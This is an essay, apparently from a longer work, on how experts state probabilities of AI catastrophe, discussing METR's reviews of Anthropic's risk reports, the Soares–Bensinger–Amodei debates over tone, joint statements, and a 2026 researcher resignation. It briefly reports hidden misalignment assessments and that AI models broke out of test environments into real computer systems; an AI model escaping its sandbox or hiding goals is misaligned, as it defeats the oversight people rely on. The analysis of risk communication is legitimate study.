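None of these experiments was about AI, and their results may not hold for estimates of extinction risk. A range expresses doubt about the number itself, but estimates of extinction risk suffer more from doubt about the quality of the evidence, which the experiments did not test. These estimates also come with much wider ranges. The top of the COVID-19 range was 3.4 times the bottom, while the top of an expert's "2 to 30 percent" is 15 times the bottom. Van der Bles and colleagues found signs that people trusted a number less because it seemed more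 uncertain, so an estimate of extinction risk might lose more trust than an unemployment figure does. Some of that loss would be appropriate, since a guess deserves less trust than a statistic. The BBC readers also began with a high opinion of the statisticians, and people may not think as highly of an employee of an AI company.

The experiments measured trust, so they don't show whether admitting doubt makes people less alarmed or less willing to act. But they give no reason to think that a speaker must claim certainty to be believed. They suggest that an expert who says "about 10 percent, and I could defend anything from 2 to 30" will probably keep more trust than one who says only that the risk is very uncertain.

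### Probability words

Experts who don't want to give a number often use words such as "likely" or "low", but listeners interpret these words differently from one another, as Heuer's NATO officers did. People also interpret ranges differently. In one study that van der Bles and colleagues cite, people's existing views on climate change or gun laws influenced which parts of an ambiguous range they thought most likely. A central estimate leaves less room for existing views to have this effect.

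Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, shows how much can depend on such words. Its headings call it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Of the four supporting claims beneath, two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four mildly reassuring claims add up to a very reassuring one depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent, "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and each claim starts from an even chance. If the claims rest on separate evidence, together they lower the probability to about 2 percent. If they all rest on the same evidence, it should stay near 20 percent. The wording fits both cases, so readers need numbers, or at least an account of how the evidence overlaps, to tell which one the company means.

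Words show the direction of a change better than its size. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's rating for this kind of risk had moved from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Readers can tell that Anthropic had become more worried, but not whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown twentyfold. The same post describes the rating for automated research as "low", but with "noticeably less conviction" than before. A one-word rating cannot express that loss of conviction, so a speaker has to state it separately.

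### The parts of a sound statement

A sound statement about AI catastrophe has seven parts. The event, deadline and condition define what the probability refers to, and the other four help a listener understand how to use it.

| Part | Question | What a listener may assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What would happen? | Everyone dies, even if the speaker means a takeover |
| Deadline | By when? | Within a few years |
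| Condition | Assuming what? | Nothing, so the number is a forecast |
| Estimate or range | How likely is it? | Whatever the listener already feared |
| Firmness | How good is the evidence? | Somebody measured the risk |
| Grounds for revision | What would change the estimate? | Nothing would |
| Action | What does the estimate justify? | The speaker wants all AI development to stop |

How firm an estimate is may be the hardest part to convey, because listeners have to trust the speaker's choice of "robust" or "tentative" just as they have to trust the estimate itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on an incident investigation for the testing group METR, recommends publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that outsiders can form their own views. She complains that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too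 imprecise to verify or disprove. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. A speaker who agrees with her should attach a date to any reassurance.

When people say what would change their estimate, they should name observable events. For example, "I would halve my estimate if independent teams could reliably find goals that other researchers hid in AI systems" describes a test that somebody could run. "I would worry less if alignment went well" doesn't help, because people may not know whether it has gone well until too late.

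### Two sentences rewritten

Imagine a researcher who gives an even chance that someone will build superintelligence by 2050, and a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover by then if someone does. Ignoring other routes, her overall estimate is 15 percent. She tells an interviewer:

> AI is going to wipe us out unless we stop it now.

She could have said:

> I think there is about a 15 percent chance that AI takes control away from humanity by 2050. That assumes an even chance that someone builds superintelligence by then, and a 30 percent chance that we lose control if they do. This estimate is my judgement, and I could defend anything from 5 to 30 percent. I would halve my estimate if independent teams could reliably find hidden goals in AI systems. But 15 percent is an appalling risk to take with everyone's lives, and it easily justifies compulsory outside testing.

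The rewrite replaces "is going to" with a 15 percent chance, which is her actual estimate, and "wipe us out" with a loss of control, because she thinks people might survive a takeover. The original also implied that stopping AI would make everyone safe and that nothing else would help. She believes neither, and the rewrite asks for testing instead. With the imaginary costs above and a loss of 1,000 units, any probability from 5 to 30 percent justifies testing but not the halt.

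She has kept the word "appalling", which expresses a judgement about the stakes. She can hold that judgement with complete conviction even though her estimate is 15 percent. If she favours a halt, she should argue that extinction would be worse than 1,000 units or that a halt would be less bad than 300. Raising her estimate to 90 percent because she wants the halt would be dishonest.

The evasive speaker is an executive at an AI company who privately puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 5 percent. He tells a committee:

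> AI could have very serious consequences, and experts disagree about the risks, so continued vigilance is essential.

On the same pattern, this becomes:

> I think there is about a 5 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, even with the precautions I expect people to take. I have little hard evidence for that number, and I could defend anything from 2 to 15 percent. An AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people would raise my estimate. The risk is high enough that governments should require outside testing of the most capable models before release, including ours.

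The rewrite replaces "could" with 5 percent, and "very serious consequences", which might mean anything from lost jobs to extinction, with a specific number of deaths and a date. He was right that experts disagree, but he mentioned only that and avoided giving his own opinion. The rewrite gives his opinion, along with a range and an admission that the evidence is thin. It also replaces "continued vigilance", which didn't call for any specific action, with compulsory testing, which the committee can accept or reject. The committee can also check later whether he meant it.

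The researcher now sounds less certain than before, and the executive sounds more alarmed. Their estimates still differ by a factor of three and are for different events, but both recommend the same precaution.

Both rewrites are too long for most broadcasts. If there is room for only one sentence, the event, the deadline and the number should be in the same clause, so that anyone who quotes the number is likely to quote the rest. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes a good example from Hinton, who said he would tell governments that there is "a 10% chance these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". Governments wouldn't learn from this how firm the estimate is or what to do about it, but they would know what he means.

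### How METR agreed and disagreed at once

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess but did not accept Anthropic's case for it. They agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

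Someone can call the risk low and the safety test poor without contradiction. Suppose a model's limited abilities suggest only a 4 percent chance that it is dangerous, and the test misses half of all dangerous models but passes every safe one. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 2 percent, which is low mainly because it was low before the test. For a much more capable model that starts at 40 percent, the chance of danger would still be 25 percent after a pass. Reassurance that depends on weak capabilities therefore stops holding as capabilities improve, and METR's wording makes that dependence clear.

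METR's review also meets other requirements of a sound statement by naming the harm, covering models from a particular period and describing its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call their work "relatively lightweight", explain that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and disclose that the company could have vetoed publication. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. The main weakness is the word "low", which one reader could take to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million.

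METR (2026) followed the same pattern in an earlier review, from May, of Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR agreed with the claim, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research. Because METR gave these reasons, readers who find them weak can challenge them directly.

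In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. People can respond to such a warning by preparing for the next models, without claiming that the present ones are about to cause a disaster.

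People who repeat a two-part statement may drop one part, but this is not inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". This ten-word heading leaves out METR's reasons but keeps both parts.

### Common faults

"Could" applies to an event with a one in a million chance and to one with a 99 percent chance. Christiano's statement that most people "could die" if humanity lost control of superintelligence therefore leaves readers to guess how likely he thinks that outcome is. The word is useful for saying that something is possible, but a speaker who wants people to act on the possibility should add a number.

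Listeners often mistake a conditional claim for a forecast, and speakers sometimes encourage the mistake. Bensinger and colleagues write that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. Their next paragraph drops the condition and refers to laboratories building "tech that is likely to cause human extinction". Someone who gives extinction a 95 percent chance if superintelligence arrives this decade should also state how likely she thinks that arrival is, or say that she has no view. Otherwise, a journalist may report the 95 percent without the condition.

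A lower bound on its own is also easy to misread. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 90, so one reader may take 10 as his estimate while another imagines something far worse. With the imaginary costs above, the bound is enough to justify testing, but it doesn't show whether a halt would be worthwhile. Readers would learn much more from "at least 10 percent, and probably not more than 30."

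Test results can also sound like forecasts. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. That figure covers only simulated crises, and the chance of a real nuclear attack also depends on how real crises develop and how far leaders follow an AI's advice. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should mention the test in the same sentence.

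Comparisons with aircraft have the opposite problem. Like Hinton's bus, they make a guess sound like a measurement. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still doesn't know how to make it safe. This conveys well why ordinary people find 10 percent intolerable. But engineers can test a new aircraft's engines and wings before anyone boards, and a listener may assume that the 10 percent for AI comes from similar tests. A speaker can keep the comparison and correct that impression by adding, "Nobody has crash records for superintelligence, so my 10 percent is a judgement, but I would not board a plane if I thought it had anywhere near that chance of crashing."

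## How do people worried about AI disagree over how strongly to speak?

People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe often disagree about how bluntly to say so. Some think cautious wording hides the danger, while others think blunt wording puts off the people who could reduce it. They also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who sounds timid may be honestly reporting a lower estimate.

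### Soares's case for plain speaking

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) urges worried people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often". He argues that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they are more likely to take the danger seriously if she treats it as an obvious and serious threat than if she seems ashamed of thinking that AI will kill everyone. He adds that she need not sound fringe, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern.

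Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of what people say rather than their tone. A speaker can politely tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, as long as she names the danger that worries her most. One of his examples of courage is telling someone "this is your most likely cause of death". He finds courage lacking when someone whose real fear is superintelligence warns that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. His test is whether what people say matches what they believe, so the same warning would be frank from someone who mainly fears bioweapons.

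Some of Soares's evidence comes from a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official responded by expressing worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged the official. But the official was already worried, so the story doesn't show that blunt speech would persuade someone who wasn't.

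Soares also describes how people responded when he and Yudkowsky asked them to endorse their book. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with a distant personal connection to the pair, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well too. Few famous strangers replied to their emails, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly.

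This is weak evidence that bluntness works. Even if only half of all national security professionals would praise such a book, at least five of a random seven would do so about 23 percent of the time. Nobody sent a milder version of the book to a similar group, so the praise may have been for its arguments rather than its bluntness. The members of Congress stayed silent, which suggests they still thought speaking plainly would hurt them politically.

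### The lesson of a failed bill

Soares and a friend who had helped write SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, drew opposite conclusions from its failure. The bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it.

The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too mild to be believed, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He points out that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI as an ordinary industry, and about regulation as a burden that would hold America back against China or protect established companies. Soares admits that the evidence fits both explanations. The book's endorsements later surprised the friend, who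 nevertheless warned that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

Buck Shlegeris, who criticized the book's unqualified claim, argued in the comments that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing to supporting it. Soares answered that he remembered expecting a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. They were partly judging the bill by different goals. Shlegeris wanted a law that would reduce the risk a little, and thought SB 1047 would have done so. Soares was more concerned that politicians had learned from the bill to see AI as a problem that paperwork could fix.

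### Confident about what?

Shlegeris agrees that nobody should sound ashamed of a belief, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, or whether she is an ideologue, and they may feel unable to ask why she believes it. He tries to signal that some of his claims, such as "AI is a huge deal", need less argument than others, such as the claim that AI might want to take people's resources. He admits he made this mistake himself in a talk, which a blogger criticized for treating strange beliefs as obvious.

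Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. He worried that people who spend their time arguing over whether the risk is 25 percent or more than 90 percent come to think of themselves as unsure, and then give a vague answer when an official asks how bad things look. He wants them to start with what they are quite sure of, which is that companies are reckless to build superintelligence with so little understanding of it.

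This advice works for people who are confident of that claim, whatever probability they assign to catastrophe. Another commenter, who disagrees with Soares on many subjects, made the same point, suggesting that people find the position they do hold with conviction. That position could be that the threat is real and society should do more about it, rather than that everyone will die.

But a lower estimate of the risk can also change what a person can honestly say. One commenter, speaking from "the 25% perspective", could not simply say that AI development is ridiculous and should stop, because a badly designed halt might make many possible futures much worse. The commenter compared making that demand to Iranian leftists confidently saying that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it. Shlegeris doubted that disputes over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent made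 anyone hesitant in front of officials. He thought it mattered more that so many safety researchers work for AI companies.

Someone else noticed that many people with moderate estimates privately wish everyone would stop, but fear a harmful halt, and so tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. The commenter at 25 percent agreed that this was an easy mistake, admitted making it, and now tries to mention the wish as well. Soares's advice seems most useful here, because the wish is a large part of what these people think and they can mention it without raising their estimates.

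Soares also criticizes people who think the chance of disaster is substantial but tell an audience to worry about AI even if the chance is tiny. A commenter explained that this fails because most people regularly hear appeals to act on remote possibilities with enormous stakes, and have learned to ignore them. But Soares went too far in saying that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small. Other commenters knew of informed sceptics who put it at about 1 percent.

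### Quoting the low end of a range

An older dispute is about people who give a low number they can easily defend instead of their best guess. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) contained an early version of his six-step estimate, and in the comments Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained about this as a wider habit in the effective altruism movement.

One of Bensinger's examples was a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Bensinger granted that speakers have a sensible reason to give only a lower bound, since it is easier to argue for and is enough to justify the action they have in mind. But readers do not learn the speaker's actual estimate, and they remember the lowest number they saw, an effect psychologists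 call anchoring.

Bensinger also criticized 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Its 2017 summary put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1 to 10 percent. Because this was a full range rather than a lower bound, he objected that the top was too low. He believed that more than 80 percent of specialists put the risk above 10 percent. If so, 80,000 Hours had left most of them outside its range without telling readers. "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism", he wrote. He compared understating the risk to experts playing down their fears early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each decision to sound calm may seem reasonable, but together they give everyone a distorted picture.

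Carlsmith answered that Bensinger's description of specialists did not match his own evidence about researchers outside MIRI, and another reader offered to bet against Bensinger's description. Carlsmith accepted that people deciding what to prepare for should pay attention to the higher estimates, but he wanted to keep that decision separate from his best guess. He warned that people can also inflate a number "for the sake of erring on the side of caution", and said he had tried to avoid both errors.

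Stating only a lower bound is defensible only while the listener is considering the action the speaker had in mind. Suppose an expert's best guess is 15 percent, but she tells officials "at least 1 percent" because that is enough to justify outside testing. A year later, they consider a stricter measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 percent. If they remember 1 percent, they will reject the measure, even though her best guess supports it. If she then says 15 percent, they may suspect her of raising the number to get what she wants. She could have avoided the problem by giving both figures at the start.

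### Moral clarity

The blogger Scott Alexander once asked MIRI why he should give it a grant when newer groups had more polished staff or famous supporters. Its answer was "moral clarity". Scott Alexander's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contrasts this with the uncertainty of most people in AI safety, including Alexander himself, whose P(doom) is below 25 percent:

| | Most of the field | MIRI |
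|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI turns catastrophically against humanity | Perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent | About 95 to 99 percent (Alexander's guess) |
| Will the danger become clearer in time? | Probably | It would be unsafe to count on it |
| What it asks for now | Honest and transparent companies, support for the more responsible ones, and research into AI systems' goals | An immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable |
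| Why it thinks its message works | Moderation keeps academics, companies and governments listening | The public is tired of evasive language and ready for a clear case |

MIRI considers the moderate programme far too weak for the danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent thinks a ban has risks of its own and would rather prepare now and decide later. The gap between their probabilities explains much of the difference in tone. It would sound absurd to ask for transparency rules in the voice of someone facing certain death, or to propose an emergency ban calmly.

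Alexander thinks both sides sincerely believe what they say and would not change it for publicity. He also notices that, "coincidentally", each side thinks its own message is the better publicity. That is a good reason to distrust what either side says about persuasion. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk cannot show which message persuades better, because nobody gave a moderate talk to a comparable audience.

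Some objections to MIRI's style come from people who share its fears. Transformer's *Book Review: 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2025) finds the book's core arguments fairly intuitive and its demands understandable given its authors' beliefs, but calls the writing smug. The review complains that they present their policies in "the most shocking way possible", for instance by talking about bombing data centres when they could have noted that every international agreement is ultimately backed by the threat of force. Alexander would also have played this down, saying only that they want an ordinary arms control treaty. Soares could accept such changes without giving up his main point, since the demand would be the same.

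### Do AI companies soften the message?

Bensinger's most serious charge is against Anthropic. In a 2026 reply to Alexander, he wrote of an "egregious candor gap" between the company's average public statement and the most frightening paragraphs that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published. Amodei has also said there is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", but he was answering a question on stage, and few people outside the field would know what the number meant. Bensinger thinks a company building something so dangerous should put the warning on its front page.

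Bensinger also objects that Amodei has described long-term AI risks to lawmakers as "abstract and distant", though Amodei expects extremely powerful AI within a few years. Bensinger quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks Amodei's writing implies that Anthropic has the technical problem covered, and who expects that many of its own safety staff disagree. At least one of them had disagreed by September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned, and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon had accused the whole industry of softening its language. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear.

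Bensinger proposes a reasonable test, which is to average a company's statements and give more weight to those it promotes most. But he supports his verdict with examples rather than a count. Coxon's account is more direct evidence that some people say less in public than they believe, though it comes from one former employee and doesn't show how common this is.

Amodei gave his view of how to talk about the danger in a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings, but some of the warnings are strong. Amodei writes that "humanity needs to wake up" and that the people closest to the technology must "simply tell the truth". He also thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, and he adds a disclaimer that tells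 readers little about how worried he is: "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

Alexander defended Amodei and others by saying that they do not call the situation hopeless because "they genuinely believe something different from you". Amodei's essay supports this, since he calls misalignment a real risk but rejects the idea that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". Bensinger replied that he had never asked Anthropic to call the situation hopeless, and that a company can believe it has a chance of solving alignment and still warn people, loudly and plainly, that it may fail. He is right that the two are compatible. Amodei's moderate estimate therefore explains why he does not predict doom, but not why a 25 percent chance of disaster gets so little prominence.

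### Do absolutists discredit the cause?

Amodei, by contrast, thinks some people warning about AI have spoken too strongly. His first principle for discussing AI risk is "Avoid doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the danger. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 enthusiasm for AI was driving many political decisions. He prefers to start with limited rules and look for evidence that would support stronger ones.

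The order of events fits his story but does not show that the alarmists caused the change. The comments by Cruz and Vance that Soares collected were about China and competition, not alarmists, and governments had economic reasons to favour AI whatever anyone said about extinction. Amodei's sentence about religion also does not address whether the pessimists are correct. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats "doomerism" as a slur and accuses Amodei of pretending that the sensible position lies midway between two equally unreasonable sides.

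Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, presumably because people who hold it may stop trying. Bensinger answers that a better example is Amodei's own claim that the United States and China could never agree to stop, since governments that believe it will not try. Alexander complains that MIRI and a few allies attack every strategy except their own, while most of the field is trying many desperate strategies at once. Bensinger asks how his criticism of Anthropic obstructs the company's work, and notes that Amodei has criticized MIRI's position too.

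Both styles can mislead. In his short review of the book, William MacAskill wrote that the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI was "enormously important". Bensinger thought a person might politely say that about a risk of one in 10,000, and assumed that MacAskill was broadly content with how things were going. This reading shocked Shlegeris, who believed that MacAskill put the risk of takeover at around 5 percent, thought that was far too high and saw the companies as reckless. Including a number in the review would have prevented much of the confusion.

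In the same exchange, Bensinger thought that MacAskill and MIRI probably agreed on most of what Bensinger cared about, including that the AI companies are irresponsible and that a slowdown might be needed. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised a much stronger claim, that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone, and that it was reasonable for critics to discuss it. Bensinger still wished that MacAskill had mentioned the agreement, and both his complaint and Shlegeris's seem fair.

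### What people can sign together

Joint statements let people with very different estimates of the risk sign the same text, usually by leaving the estimates out. The Center for AI Safety released the best-known one on 30 May 2023. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says in its preamble that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement itself is a single sentence saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

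The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for much more in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until building it has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon among the first signatories, and the institute's site later listed 71,390 signatures.

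Neither statement mentions a probability, but each fits some credences better than others:

| Signatory's probability of extinction from AI | 2023 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Hard to sign sincerely | Possible, for someone worried about jobs, freedom or national security |
| 1 percent | Compatible, because extinction would be so bad | Compatible, if she thinks waiting would cost little |
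| 20 percent | Compatible | Compatible, unless she expects a ban to fail or backfire |
| 95 percent or more | Compatible, but much weaker than her belief | Compatible, though she may want a wider ban |

The introduction to the 2025 statement lists economic and political dangers as well as extinction, which helps explain the "close to zero" row. Someone who signed it therefore supports a prohibition but could have a high or low P(doom). Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent after allowing for other people's views, signed both statements. Amodei, who puts it at 10 to 25 percent, signed the 2023 statement, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says no head of a leading American AI company accepted his invitation to sign the 2025 one.

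*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides worried people into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race at all. Tegmark says the 2023 statement attracted both groups and the 2025 statement separates them. Several readers rejected the division. One wanted governments to try hard for global coordination and wanted safety research in case they failed, but did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. Another had signed in 2023 and liked the 2025 statement's condition about scientific consensus, but would not let public opinion decide the matter. An OpenAI employee feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy.

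In his essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that he, Hassabis and Elon Musk should sign anyway, since all three have said they would slow down if they could or wish they had more time. Someone can consistently want everyone to stop while doubting that a ban would achieve it. But signing would make that wish public, and leaders make an agreement less likely if they stay silent because they don't expect one.

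Researchers who support a ban on superintelligence may still refuse to sign a statement calling for one. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* (Ishual et al., 2025) lists the reasons alignment researchers gave for not signing a different statement that Ishual and colleagues had circulated. Some disliked an ambiguous term or wanted their own concern included, and others wanted to save their political influence for a crisis. Ishual and colleagues answer that a sentence short enough for the public to remember cannot contain everyone's caveats, and that the public takes experts' silence as a sign that they are not worried. They still think it reasonable for a person to refuse if the sentence misstates her view. One reader suggested asking researchers what they would sign before writing anything, and thought the 2023 sentence probably came from a long process of that kind.

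Wording that makes a statement easy to sign can also hide disagreement about what it would mean in practice. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Other supporters want a ban. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark answers that experts and legislators can settle the legal definitions once there is the political will to act.

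## What happened when expert estimates reached the general public?

For years, P(doom) estimates circulated mainly among people who already followed AI closely. In September 2026, an estimate given in reply to a colleague's resignation reached a much wider audience.

### The posts of 8 September

Jacob Coxon announced on X late on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), which dates the post to Monday, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how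 much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave an estimate 83 minutes later, judging by the timestamps on the copies of both posts in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Hubinger said Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

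Hubinger wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" about his estimate of the probability. Some readers still took the post as a statement by Anthropic. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded under a headline saying that the company had just threatened to kill billions of people.

Two more Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, who said he was not speaking for the company, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

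City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also stressed that current models posed little risk. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems help to build more capable successors. His original post mentioned superintelligence but did not connect the 10 percent to it, so someone who read only the post could have thought he meant today's chatbots.

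### How far the posts spread

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and far fewer people had noticed. Lichtenberg gives the view counts for two earlier posts, and Osterhout's copies show the counts for the September ones about a week after they appeared:

| Post | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million |
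| Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million |
| Hubinger's reply to Coxon | September 2026 | 42.3 million |

Huamani (2026) says in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The actual number was probably smaller, because X can count the same person more than once. Coxon's post had four times as many views as Hubinger's, so many people who saw the resignation on X may have learned of the 10 percent figure only from the news, if at all.

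Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument made the difference, since better-known people had made it before. He points instead to public anger about data centres, which had become majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of people opposed building data centres rapidly and 77 percent worried about higher electricity bills. People who already resented the industry had a new reason to distrust it. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

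Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert calls this opportunistic media work rather than a political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far.

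Lichtenberg also suggests an explanation unrelated to the merits of the warning. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. The support from his colleagues is some evidence, but less than four separate opinions would be, because all four had worked at the same company and heard the same arguments there.

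### What Anthropic and politicians did

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press on 9 September. A spokesperson later told reporters that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson added that the world would benefit if AI companies agreed on a lawful and verifiable way to pace their releases. In the remarks City AM quotes, the company did not endorse or dispute Hubinger's number.

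On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Osterhout, Musk and Altman soon said publicly that they agreed with it.

In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell". But he thought a pause was impossible because China would not join, and said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots." Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and, as Axios reports, invited senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and a testing regime were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

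Cruz and Sanders both sounded frightened but drew opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether other countries would stop too, which an estimate of extinction risk can't settle.

In Britain, a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In a letter to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, among others, he noted that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw "marketing hype" before the companies sold shares. He wrote that governments had to step in "either way". All of these politicians responded within about a week, with statements and proposals rather than new laws.

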